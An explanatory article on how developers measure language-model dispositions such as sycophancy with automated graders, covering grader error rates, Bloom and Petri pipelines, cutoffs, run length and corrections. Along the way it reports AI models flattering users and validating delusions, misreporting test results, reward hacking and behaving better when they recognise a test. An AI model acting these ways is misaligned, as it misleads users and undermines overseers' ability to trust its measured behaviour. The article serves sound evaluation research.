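# Measuring how often a language model shows a disposition, using automated graders

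## Why behavioral corrections lack a class label to score against

Developers often retrain a large language model to get rid of a habit, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or deception. Such a habit is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026), in *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, use the word in nearly the same sense. To find out whether the retraining worked, developers sample replies from the model before and after, have another language model decide which replies show the habit, and compare the two percentages.

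Researchers in image classification have also, for years, trained bad habits out of models and measured how much of each habit remains. But they have a stored label for every image, and much of the difficulty in measuring a language model's dispositions comes from not having one.

### Scoring a correction on labeled images

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. For example, if nearly every duck in the training photographs is on water, a bird classifier may learn to use water to identify ducks. That rule works on similar photographs but fails when a duck is on a lawn.

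Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) dataset and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Each image is labeled by the bird's species. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled waterbirds, and all other species are labeled landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds appear over land.

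Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the training counts as 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would still get 95% of these images right, so average accuracy barely reflects the problem. Worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups, makes it visible. Sagawa and colleagues also balanced the test images, placing each kind of bird on land and on water equally often, so that there were enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

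With ordinary training, the classifier reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% in its worst group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average loss. Combining it with regularization, which keeps a network from fitting every training image, raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4% and lowered the average to 93.5%. The standard deviations printed beside these figures imply a worst group of roughly 640 test images, so the mistakes in it fell from about 230 to about 55, which anyone with the images and labels can recount.

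Roder and Schweighofer reran the comparison and got 74.9% for ordinary training and 82.2% for group DRO, a much smaller gain than in the original comparison. One likely reason is that they decided when to stop training by plain accuracy on held-out images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy. The teams differed in how they trained, but both scored the result by checking a predicted label against a stored one.

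The method also works when the input is text. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on MultiNLI, a task in which a model reads two sentences and labels whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The shortcut there is that words such as "never" tend to appear in examples labeled as contradictions. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, and counting correct answers again required only stored labels. Scoring becomes difficult when the model's output is text.

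### Scoring a correction on free text

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good before the release, and none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

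OpenAI's next generation of models brought a correction by retraining. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores for replies to conversations resembling real traffic: 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. This is a before-and-after comparison like the one for Waterbirds, but OpenAI does not present the score as a share of replies, and there are no stored correct answers that an outsider could use to recount it.

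It is hard to see how reference answers for a behavior like sycophancy could exist, because nobody can write out in advance all the replies that show it and all the replies that don't. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan and asks for an opinion. A reply that gushes over the plan is sycophantic, and so is one that lists the flaws accurately but tells the user to go ahead anyway. A warm reply that advises against the plan is not sycophantic, though it may share many sentences with the gushing one.

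The features that people associate with sycophancy also don't always increase together. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a language model rated 175 responses, written at seven levels of sycophancy, on seven attributes. Overt flattery rose steeply with the level. Conformity to the user's beliefs rose much less, and was higher at the first sycophantic level (1.68 on a scale of 0 to 4) than at the most extreme one (0.96). Someone who looks for flattery and someone who looks for conformity would therefore rank the same replies differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes the more general problem that sycophancy is "hard to measure when there is no right answer to violate."

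Someone has to read a model's replies to measure its dispositions, because asking the model about itself is unreliable. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared what models claim about their own tendencies with the advice they give in realistic scenarios, and found that models often rate themselves low on impulsiveness but lean toward impulsive advice.

When there are thousands of replies, a language model usually decides whether each one shows the behavior, using a written description of the behavior called a rubric. This model is called a grader, though many papers call it a judge or an autograder. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), for instance, uses a rubric that describes a sycophantic response as one that puts pleasing the user first, through excessive agreement, praise and validation, and the grader gives a score from 0 to 100. Turning such scores into a rate requires further choices,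 such as a cutoff.

### Measuring the grader on 100 outputs

Developers want to know the disposition rate, which is the share of outputs that show the behavior across a stated set of situations. The rate can vary a good deal with the situations chosen. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), one correction method left the small model Gemma-2-2B with a sycophancy score of 50.12% on political questions and 90.41% on philosophical ones.

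What developers get is the share of outputs that the grader flags. To see how far the two differ, they need reference labels, the verdicts that they treat as correct when they check a grader. These usually come from people. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), for example, three experts independently labeled 140 pairs of posts and responses to check the grader. Suppose that a grader and a panel of people have both judged the same 100 outputs, with these invented results:

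| | Behavior present (reference label) | Behavior absent (reference label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the output | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Grader does not flag it | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of outputs with the behavior that the grader flags, in this case 16 of 20, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of outputs without the behavior that the grader does not flag, in this case 72 of 80, or 0.90. The disposition rate is 20%, but the grader flags 24% of outputs because it wrongly flags eight and misses only four. The size of this gap depends on both the grader and how common the behavior is.

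Youden's J combines the two error measures into one number:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

In the table, J is 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that flagged 30% of outputs at random would have a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.70, so its J would be 0 and its verdicts would carry no information.

Plain accuracy is a worse guide than Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two graders that looked for safety violations in 1,000 labeled responses, 83 of which were violations. The first grader had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the second had 0.57 and 0.92. The second was more accurate, at 0.90 against 0.85, although the first had the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49. A grader that never flagged anything would be more accurate than either, with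 917 correct verdicts out of 1,000, but its J would be 0.

"Positive" here means that the behavior is present. Some papers instead count a correct answer as positive. This swaps sensitivity and specificity, as Collot and colleagues point out, but leaves J unchanged.

### Label, scorer and unit

The bird classifier's labels describe the input photographs and were fixed before training. The baseline (the model before the correction) and the corrected model classify the same photographs, so both can be scored against the same labels. Sycophancy is a property of the output. A retrained model writes new replies, and people's labels for the old replies do not carry over. Every comparison therefore needs new verdicts, and in practice the grader supplies nearly all of them.

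The scorer for Waterbirds is also independent of the model's style, since the classifier can only answer "waterbird" or "landbird" and the scorer only tests whether two labels are equal. A grader reads prose, so style could affect its result. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* notes that models often adjust their tone, politeness and empathy toward a user without changing their stance on what the user did, so its grader has to label the stance alone. Whether a grader can separate stance from tone has to be tested. This is especially important when measuring a correction, because training against sycophancy may well change the tone along with the substance, and the grader's errors can then differ between the two models compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyzes this case.

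Text also lacks a fixed unit to count. An image classifier makes one prediction per image, but with text someone has to choose what to count, such as claims or responses, and that choice can change the result considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports that, compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main had a 26% smaller share of false claims and 44% fewer responses with at least one major false claim. The first figure includes minor errors, so the two measures differ in severity as well as unit.

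The denominator can also change. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) defines the sycophancy rate as the fraction of scored responses that the grader judges sycophantic, and on opinion questions it excludes responses with no clear stance. For example, a baseline model might give 60 replies agreeing with the user and 40 disagreeing, while the corrected model gives 30 agreeing, 20 disagreeing and 50 noncommittal. The rate is 60% for both models, although the number of agreeing replies has halved. It is debatable whether the 50 noncommittal replies are an improvement, but the rate doesn't reflect them at all.

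### How far the contrast holds

Image labels also contain errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the validation images of ImageNet-1k, the field's standard benchmark, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) had estimated an error rate of 6% for ImageNet and an average of at least 3.3% across ten test sets. Waterbirds takes its bird photographs from CUB, and *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) cites an error rate of about 4% in CUB's species labels. The rate for Waterbirds is probably lower, because a gull assigned to the wrong gull species is still correctly labeled a waterbird.

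Image labels also involve disputes over definitions. Volkov and colleagues' annotators had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun, and the team repeatedly revised its class definitions during the work. Deciding whether polite agreement is sycophancy poses much the same difficulty.

Still, a wrong image label is the same for both models being compared. It can make the comparison less precise and may change a close ranking. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that correcting labels did not affect rankings, while Volkov and colleagues report that their earlier partial relabeling did. But the error does not depend on what either model writes, and once someone has found it, the correction holds for every later model.

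Some language model behaviors can be scored against correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) includes an experiment against sycophancy on addition problems, where the correct sum shows whether the model was right to agree with the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's claim that differs from the correct answer, which a program can check. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance is not counted as sycophancy. A program can often test code that the model wrote by running it. The Waterbirds method works almost unchanged in cases like these, and a developer who can use it probably should.

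*BASIL* (2025) points out that measures based on accuracy need a ground truth and detect only switches to a wrong answer, which limits their use on subjective questions. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-4o fueled users' anger, a behavior that can't be scored against a correct answer. The reference label for such behavior has to come from people applying a rubric, and they don't always agree. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, independently labeled 48 interactions as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate. Their pairwise agreement was 86.1%, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when annotators always agree, was 0.67.

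## How free-form outputs are turned into a rate

To measure a habit such as sycophancy as a percentage, a developer must define the behavior, generate situations where it could appear, sample the model's outputs, have a grader score them, pick a cutoff above which a score counts as the behavior, and average the results. All of these choices affect the rate, and several can affect the baseline and the corrected model differently.

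### Bloom, from a description to a rate

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, automated these steps in Bloom, an open-source tool that it released in December 2025. A researcher writes a configuration file, called a seed, that describes the behavior and sets options such as the length of the conversations. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe the four stages that language models then carry out:

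1. Understanding: a model reads the description, along with any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of how the behavior appears and why it matters.
2. Ideation: a model writes scenarios meant to bring out the behavior. Each has a setting, a simulated user and a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the tested model sees before the conversation.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user in each scenario and invents the results of any tools that the tested model calls.
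4. Judgment: a grader reads the trajectory, which is the full record of one run with all its turns and tool calls, and scores the presence of the behavior from 1 to 10.

The rate is the share of runs that score 7 or more. For the release, Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviors in 16 models, with three suites of 100 runs for each pairing of model and behavior. They used Claude Opus 4.1 in all four stages. One behavior was delusional sycophancy, in which a model validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. Anthropic's summary of the results gives it a rate of 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

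Such numbers are hard to check directly because nobody knows how often these models show the behavior. Gupta and colleagues instead tested Bloom on pairs of models where they knew which one should score higher. They used a system prompt to make a Claude model adopt a quirk, such as flattering users or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted trait a model organism. The team made ten of them and hid the quirk's instructions from the grader and from the model playing the user. They ran 50 conversations with each organism and 50 with the same model without the instructions, and did all of this three times.

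Bloom separated nine of the ten organisms from their baselines. The organism that defended objects, for instance, had a rate of around 70%, against almost 0% for its baseline. The exception was the self-promotion organism, which had a rate of about 57%, against about 65% for its baseline, when the seed included example transcripts. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the baseline promotes itself about as often as the organism does.

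That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the tenth case is not evidence against the grader. But the nine successes were probably easier than most corrections would be, since explicit instructions tend to change behavior a lot, while retraining might shift a rate by only a few points. The test also doesn't show that the rates are right in absolute terms. The organism instructed to defer to users even when they are wrong had a rate of only 43–45%, and it is unclear what the correct rate would have been.

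Anthropic has since merged Bloom, in Petri 3.0, with Petri, a related Anthropic tool from October 2025 that looks for many kinds of misbehavior at once. It handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a newer implementation of Bloom that keeps the 1 to 10 score. In both Petri and Petri Bloom, the model that plays the user is called the auditor.

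### What counts as the behavior

A short description of a behavior doesn't settle how to classify many outputs. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions, challenged their answers with a scripted line such as "Are you sure?", and had a grader judge the second answer. When the first answer was correct, the model could keep it, switch to a wrong answer, or abandon it without committing to another.

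Llama-3.2-1B flipped in 43.1% of these episodes and Qwen2.5-1.5B in 41.8%, a difference of 1.3 points. But Llama also abandoned its answer in 8.2% of episodes, against 1.4% for Qwen. If abandoning counts as giving in, the combined rates are 51.4% and 43.2%, a difference of 8.2 points. Similarly, a correction that taught a model to abandon answers where it used to flip would lower the flip rate but leave the combined rate unchanged.

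Gupta and colleagues found something similar when they measured self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favor itself when it is supposed to judge neutrally. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less of this bias when it had more room to reason before answering. The bias fell because the model more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, not because it chose the other options more evenly. Most people would probably call that an improvement, but a developer who wants a model that can judge fairly might not.

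### Which situations

The choice of situations affects the measured rate of a disposition and can also reverse a comparison between two models, so a conclusion about which model has the higher rate in one situation may be wrong in another. Aamir and Bin Adil used four scripted challenges. When the user expressed doubt and asked "Are you sure?", Qwen changed its answer in 49.7% of episodes and Llama in 37.8%. When the user said that the answer was upsetting, Qwen changed its answer in 37.7% and Llama in 52.4%. The two models answered somewhat different sets of questions, because each set depended on what the model got right, but that difference alone would not explain why the order reverses.

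Scenarios written by a language model reflect that model's own leanings. Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Adding two example questions to the seed, one from each side, made the new questions more politically charged overall. A tested model that takes sides only on charged questions would get a different rate of bias from each of these sets.

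Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) treats its scores as meaningful mainly in relation to one another, because the absolute values depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out the behavior, and that number is largely arbitrary. Comparing two models on the same set of scenarios removes part of this problem, but the ranking can still depend on the settings. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models on self-preferential bias under various settings and used Kendall's W to measure how far the rankings agreed, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means no agreement. W was 0.66 across different numbers of example transcripts and 0.63 across conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort for the models running the test. Anthropic's summary describes the rankings as largely consistent, which seems generous given the 0.38. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased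 in nearly every configuration, so the best model was easier to identify than the order of the other three.

### Adaptive and fixed tests

In a Bloom run, an auditor model plays the user and responds to what the tested model writes, so the baseline and the corrected model have different conversations even if both start from the same scenario. Suppose the baseline endorses a user's delusion straight away. The corrected model declines, so the auditor tries more persuasive versions until the corrected model endorses it too. Both runs count as positive, although the corrected model needed far more pressure to give in, so the rate would understate the effect of the correction.

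The score also depends on how well the auditor draws out the behavior. For three of their quirks, Gupta and colleagues had four different models run the same scenarios and kept the grader the same. One of these quirks makes the tested model steadily more peppy as the conversation goes on. The organism and its baseline were about 1 point apart on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about 6 points when the other models did. A developer who used GPT-5 to test a correction for this quirk would have found very little of the quirk to correct.

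Petri gives the auditor even more freedom by letting it roll a conversation back and try a different approach. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a user in the early stages of a manic episode wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the tested model urges caution, the auditor can go back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. The tested model has no memory of the first attempt, but the grader sees every branch. A model that resists may face more branches and so have more chances to fail. Rollback is useful for discovering what a model can be talked into, but it makes a rate hard to interpret, and Meridian Labs leaves it off by default in Petri Bloom.

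Developers can reduce these differences by reusing scenarios or fixing the prompts. The original Bloom normally writes new scenarios each time, even from the same seed. Petri Bloom saves its scenarios as files, so both models can start from the same ones, although the auditor still adapts after that. The original Bloom has a static mode for single-turn tests that gives every model the same system prompt and message. Fixed prompts can also work over two turns if the second message suits almost any reply, as "Are you sure?" does. In longer conversations, scripted user messages soon stop fitting the model's replies.

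Fixed prompts seem the better default for a before-and-after comparison when a behavior can appear within a turn or two. Adaptive runs are still worth doing, because a correction may work only on the prompts its developers thought of.

### Repeating runs and averaging them

A model can behave differently each time it is given the same scenario. Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each. Scenarios with a very high or very low average score were scored consistently, while those in the middle varied a lot, because small differences in the conversation could change the outcome. So if a correction makes a model show a behavior sometimes instead of nearly always, its rate will be less stable, and the developer will need more runs to measure it.

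The number of runs can overstate the amount of evidence. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 runs consists of ten distinct scenarios in five versions each. If the model behaves similarly across the versions of a scenario, the suite provides closer to ten independent observations than 50. Small samples also produce patterns that look convincing. In their pilot, Aamir and Bin Adil found that a model abandoned correct answers only when the user said that everyone else disagreed. It did so in 5 of 24 such episodes and in none of the other 72, a difference with a p-value below 0.001. The pattern disappeared in the full experiment, where the same model abandoned correct answers in nine of 636 episodes, spread over three of the four types of user challenge.

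When each scenario has several runs, the rate also depends on whether the developer averages the scores first or applies the cutoff first. Suppose five runs of one scenario score 10, 10, 9, 2 and 1, and the cutoff is 7. Applying the cutoff first gives a rate of 60%, because three of the five runs reach it. Averaging first gives 6.4, so the scenario doesn't count as positive. Petri Bloom averages repeated runs by default but also lets the user take the highest score, which gives much higher rates. A model that shows the behavior in 20% of runs would show it at least once in five runs in 67% of scenarios, and halving the underlying rate to 10% would lower this figure only to 41%.

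### Where the cutoff falls

A cutoff discards everything about a score except which side it is on. The following table shows invented results for three models with 100 runs each:

| | Scores | Share scoring 7 or more | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 runs at 10, 60 runs at 2 | 40% | 5.2 |
| Model B | 40 runs at 7, 60 runs at 2 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Model C | 40 runs at 6, 60 runs at 2 | 0% | 3.6 |

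A correction that turned model A into model B would make its worst outputs much milder without changing the rate. If a second correction then turned model B into model C, those outputs would become only one point milder, but the rate would fall from 40% to zero. Someone who saw only the rates would think the first correction had done nothing and the second had solved the problem. Bloom can also report the average score, and a developer can publish the whole distribution, or the rate at several cutoffs, with almost no extra work.

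The cutoff should also fit the wording of the rubric. Petri Bloom has a language model write a rubric for each behavior, with separate descriptions for scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Keeping the original cutoff of 7 would split the 5–7 group, so two outputs that fit the same description could count differently. A cutoff of 8 would follow the rubric, but the new rates would not be comparable with the older ones.

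A grader asked for a plain yes or no still applies a cutoff of its own. In *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled chatbots' answers to questions about human rights as aligned with those rights, partially aligned or misaligned. Four language models then had to classify the 711 partially aligned answers as either aligned or misaligned. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini classified 62.3% of them as misaligned, and Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, 9.2%.

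The graders also gave ratings from 1 to 9, where 9 meant fully misaligned. Fanar's ratings clustered at 3, while Grok's and Gemini's clustered at 1, so a cutoff chosen for one grader doesn't carry over to another. If developers upgrade the grader after measuring the baseline, they also need to regrade the baseline's outputs.

### Turns or whole runs

Some behaviors appear only in long runs. An AI agent might spend 50 turns on a programming task and misreport a test result in one of them. A developer can grade every turn and report the share of turns flagged, or count the run as positive if any turn is flagged. The grader can also read the whole run and give it a single score, as in Bloom.

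If one flagged turn is enough to make a run positive, small errors add up. Suppose that a model never shows the behavior, and that the grader wrongly flags 1% of turns, independently of one another. The probability that a run of *n* turns contains at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a run counts as positive when any of its turns is flagged, false positives accumulate with length. For a model that never shows the behavior, a grader with a specificity of 0.99 on single turns and independent errors would flag 18.2% of 20-turn runs and 39.5% of 50-turn runs. Its specificity on 50-turn runs is therefore only about 0.60. A correction that only shortened the runs from 50 turns to 20 would appear to remove more than half of the behavior, even though the model never showed it.

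A grader's mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If a model repeats a harmless phrase throughout a run and the grader misreads it, many of the false flags will be in that run. In the extreme case, where 1% of runs have a false flag on every turn and the rest have none, 1% of runs are falsely flagged, whatever their length. The real figure is probably between this and the rate that fully independent mistakes would produce, and a developer can estimate it from how the flags cluster within runs.

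Real behavior accumulates in the same way. A model that misreports something on 2% of turns, independently, will do so at least once in 63.6% of 50-turn runs and in 33.2% of 20-turn runs. Shorter runs contain fewer incidents on average, which may be what users care about, but the model's disposition is the same because it is just as likely to misreport something on any given turn.

Reporting the share of turns keeps false flags from accumulating over longer runs, since they stay at 1% of turns whatever the length. However, it gives little weight to rare, serious acts. A single act of sabotage is 2% of the turns in a 50-turn run and 5% in a 20-turn run, so shortening the runs would raise the rate. It might be best to report both figures along with the run length, and to check whether the result holds when the grader sees only the first 20 turns of every run.

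The length of a run can also depend on the behavior. In Bloom, the model playing the user ends the conversation once it judges that the behavior has appeared. Gupta and colleagues report that 45% of runs with a 25-turn limit ended this way in their tests of self-preferential bias. A baseline model that shows the behavior early would have short runs, while a corrected model that doesn't show it would go the full 25 turns. If graders wrongly flag longer runs more often, the correction will look less effective than it is.

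They also found that self-preferential bias tended to be harder to bring out in multi-turn conversations, because the model had a chance to retract a biased answer. A grader that scores each turn still counts that answer, but one that scores the whole conversation may not, depending on the rubric.

Giving the whole run a single score avoids adding up errors from separate turns, but the grader has to find the relevant event in a long text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports results from a related task, in which a language model has to find the step where an agent's run went wrong. In a set of 311 runs, each with 30 steps and one planted error, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 picked the right step only 56% to 59% of the time. In another test, the grader followed each run turn by turn and raised an alarm when it thought something had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 raised its first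 alarm at the correct turn in 50.3% of 163 failed runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 60.7%.

All of these runs contained a failure, so the results are good evidence that graders often misplace an event in a long transcript, but only weak evidence about how often they would miss one altogether. A grader that locates an error at step 12 when it happened at step 9 would still be right to flag the run. Misplaced events matter more when the developer counts turns, or splits long transcripts into pieces and grades each one separately.

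When Xu and Gao deleted the agent's written reasoning from the 30-step runs, the three graders' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points. If a correction led a model to write down less of its reasoning, the grader might miss more of the behavior even if the model showed it just as often.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The rate will then be misleading about ordinary use, even if the grader is right about every output. Comparing the grader's labels with human labels won't reveal the problem, because the people would be reading the same outputs. If retraining meant to correct the disposition also makes the model better at recognizing tests, the rate could fall without any change in how the model treats real users.

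Across Bloom's four benchmarks, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly produced outputs that mentioned being tested. Gupta and colleagues also examined 150 runs that tested Sonnet 4.5 for self-preferential bias. The measured rate rose slightly when they removed runs in which the model seemed aware of the test or the scenario was unrealistic or invalid. Removing runs can leave the baseline and the corrected model with different scenarios, which makes the two harder to compare.

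Another option is to make the tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Anthropic found that, together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. Misaligned behavior stayed broadly similar for most models, but unprompted initiative (drastic actions that nobody had asked for) fell in several. This is probably because the changes also altered what was being tested. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that the more realistic scenarios placed the temptation later and surrounded it with mundane material, and some models missed it.

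Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They gave the auditor material from real deployments, including system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The realism win rate, which measures how hard it is to tell test transcripts from real ones, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly. The size of the gain in realism is uncertain because Menon found that graders tend to rate the second transcript they see as more realistic.

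These results suggest that recognizing a test has had only a modest effect on most measured rates so far. But Anthropic's figures cover only recognition that a model puts in writing, and a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. In Petri Bloom, the grader scores evaluation awareness and realism separately from the behavior, so a developer can at least check whether either changed after the correction. For coding agents, Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the test inside the actual product, such as Claude Code, with its real system prompt and tools.

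### Corrupted and missing verdicts

Aamir and Bin Adil used a language model as their grader because simple text matching missed replies in which the model being tested gave in. If a model gives in by writing "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", a program that searches for the correct answer, Mars, marks the reply as correct. Switching to the grader raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 points for Qwen and 24 points for Llama.

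Text matching failed again when it was used to read the grader's verdicts. The grader could answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR, and the program reading its answers checked first for the word CORRECT. Since INCORRECT contains that word, the program recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT. The first graded run of the pilot showed 190 CORRECT verdicts, 10 RETRACTED and no INCORRECT or UNCLEAR, along with 100% accuracy on the initial trivia questions. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed the error because a model with 1.5 billion parameters could not plausibly answer every question correctly, and because they had read transcripts in which it gave a wrong answer. They fixed the program by making it match whole words and check for INCORRECT first.

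This bug makes the flip rate zero for any model. A before-and-after comparison would have shown no flips, and a developer might have concluded that the baseline never had the problem. The error was visible in the counts of each verdict but not in the rate alone. Because Aamir and Bin Adil had stored the transcripts separately from the grades, they could regrade everything in minutes without rerunning the models.

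Graders can also fail to return a verdict, and the answers they leave unjudged may differ from the rest. Raad and colleagues tested four graders on 3,356 answers, of which experts had labeled 1,098 (32.7%) as misaligned. The safety filter of one grader, Fanar, rejected many of the requests, disproportionately those containing misaligned answers. With the simplest prompt, Fanar gave a verdict on 1,772 of the 2,258 aligned answers (78%) but only 406 of the misaligned ones (37%). Misaligned answers therefore made up 18.6% of those it judged, and even a grader that made no mistakes on that subset would have reported this rate instead of 32.7%.

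Fanar made mistakes and flagged only 147 answers. Its rate would be 4.4% if all 1,178 missing verdicts counted as aligned and 39.5% if they all counted as misaligned. The rate therefore depends more on how the missing verdicts are counted than on the verdicts the grader gave.

Refusals like these also distort a comparison, because the model with more bad outputs loses more of them. Raad and colleagues saw this with Grok, whose answers were misaligned more often than the other chatbots' and so led to more refusals. Suppose a correction lowers the true rate from 40% to 20%, and the grader is always right when it answers but refuses as often as Fanar did. The measured rate would fall from 23.9% to 10.5%, which would understate the drop in percentage points (13.4 instead of 20) and overstate the relative drop (56% instead of 50%).

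Evaluation software doesn't always make refusals easy to see. In Petri, a refusal by the grader used to crash the run being scored. Meridian Labs changed this in version 3.0.6, and Petri now keeps the transcript and records a missing score marked as a refusal, so a developer can count refusals separately for the baseline and the corrected model. By contrast, Petri's realism filter approves any message that the model behind it refuses to assess.

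## How grader errors bias a single rate

Even if a grader returns a verdict on every output, the share it flags usually differs from the disposition rate, because false flags and missed cases rarely cancel out. A developer who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct for the difference. In practice, the developer has to estimate both from outputs that people have labeled, and for a rare behavior this can make the corrected rate less precise than a rate calculated from people's labels alone.

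### From the true rate to the flagged share

Some flagged outputs show the behavior and others are clean outputs that the grader flagged by mistake, so

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. As the true rate rises from 0 to 100%, the flagged share therefore rises in a straight line from 1 − specificity to the sensitivity. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, it can only lie between 5% and 90%:

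| True rate | Flagged share | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 90% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 96% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 99% |

The grader overstates low rates, because there are many clean outputs to flag by mistake, and understates high ones, because there are many real cases to miss. The errors cancel when

true rate = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

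For this grader the break-even rate is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third. When the true rate is one third, the measured rate is correct even though the grader is wrong about 6.7% of outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.70, which raises the break-even rate to 75%. The paper counts a correct answer as positive, but that doesn't change the formulas.

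The 2% row is the most relevant to serious misbehavior, which is usually rare. Of 10,000 outputs, 200 show the behavior, and the grader flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 clean outputs. The measured rate is therefore 6.7% (670 flags), more than three times the true rate. Only about 27% of the flags are correct, so most of the measured rate comes from grader errors, even though the grader seems accurate.

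### Inverting the formula

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / J

In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.017 / 0.85, which recovers the true 2%.

The correction is exact only if the developer knows the grader's error rates. Suppose the developer assumes a specificity of 0.95, but it is really 0.94. The grader then flags 7.7% of outputs, and the corrected rate is about 3.2% instead of the true 2%. If specificity is really 0.96, the corrected rate is about 0.8%. An error of one percentage point in the assumed specificity can therefore move the corrected rate by more than half of the true rate in either direction.

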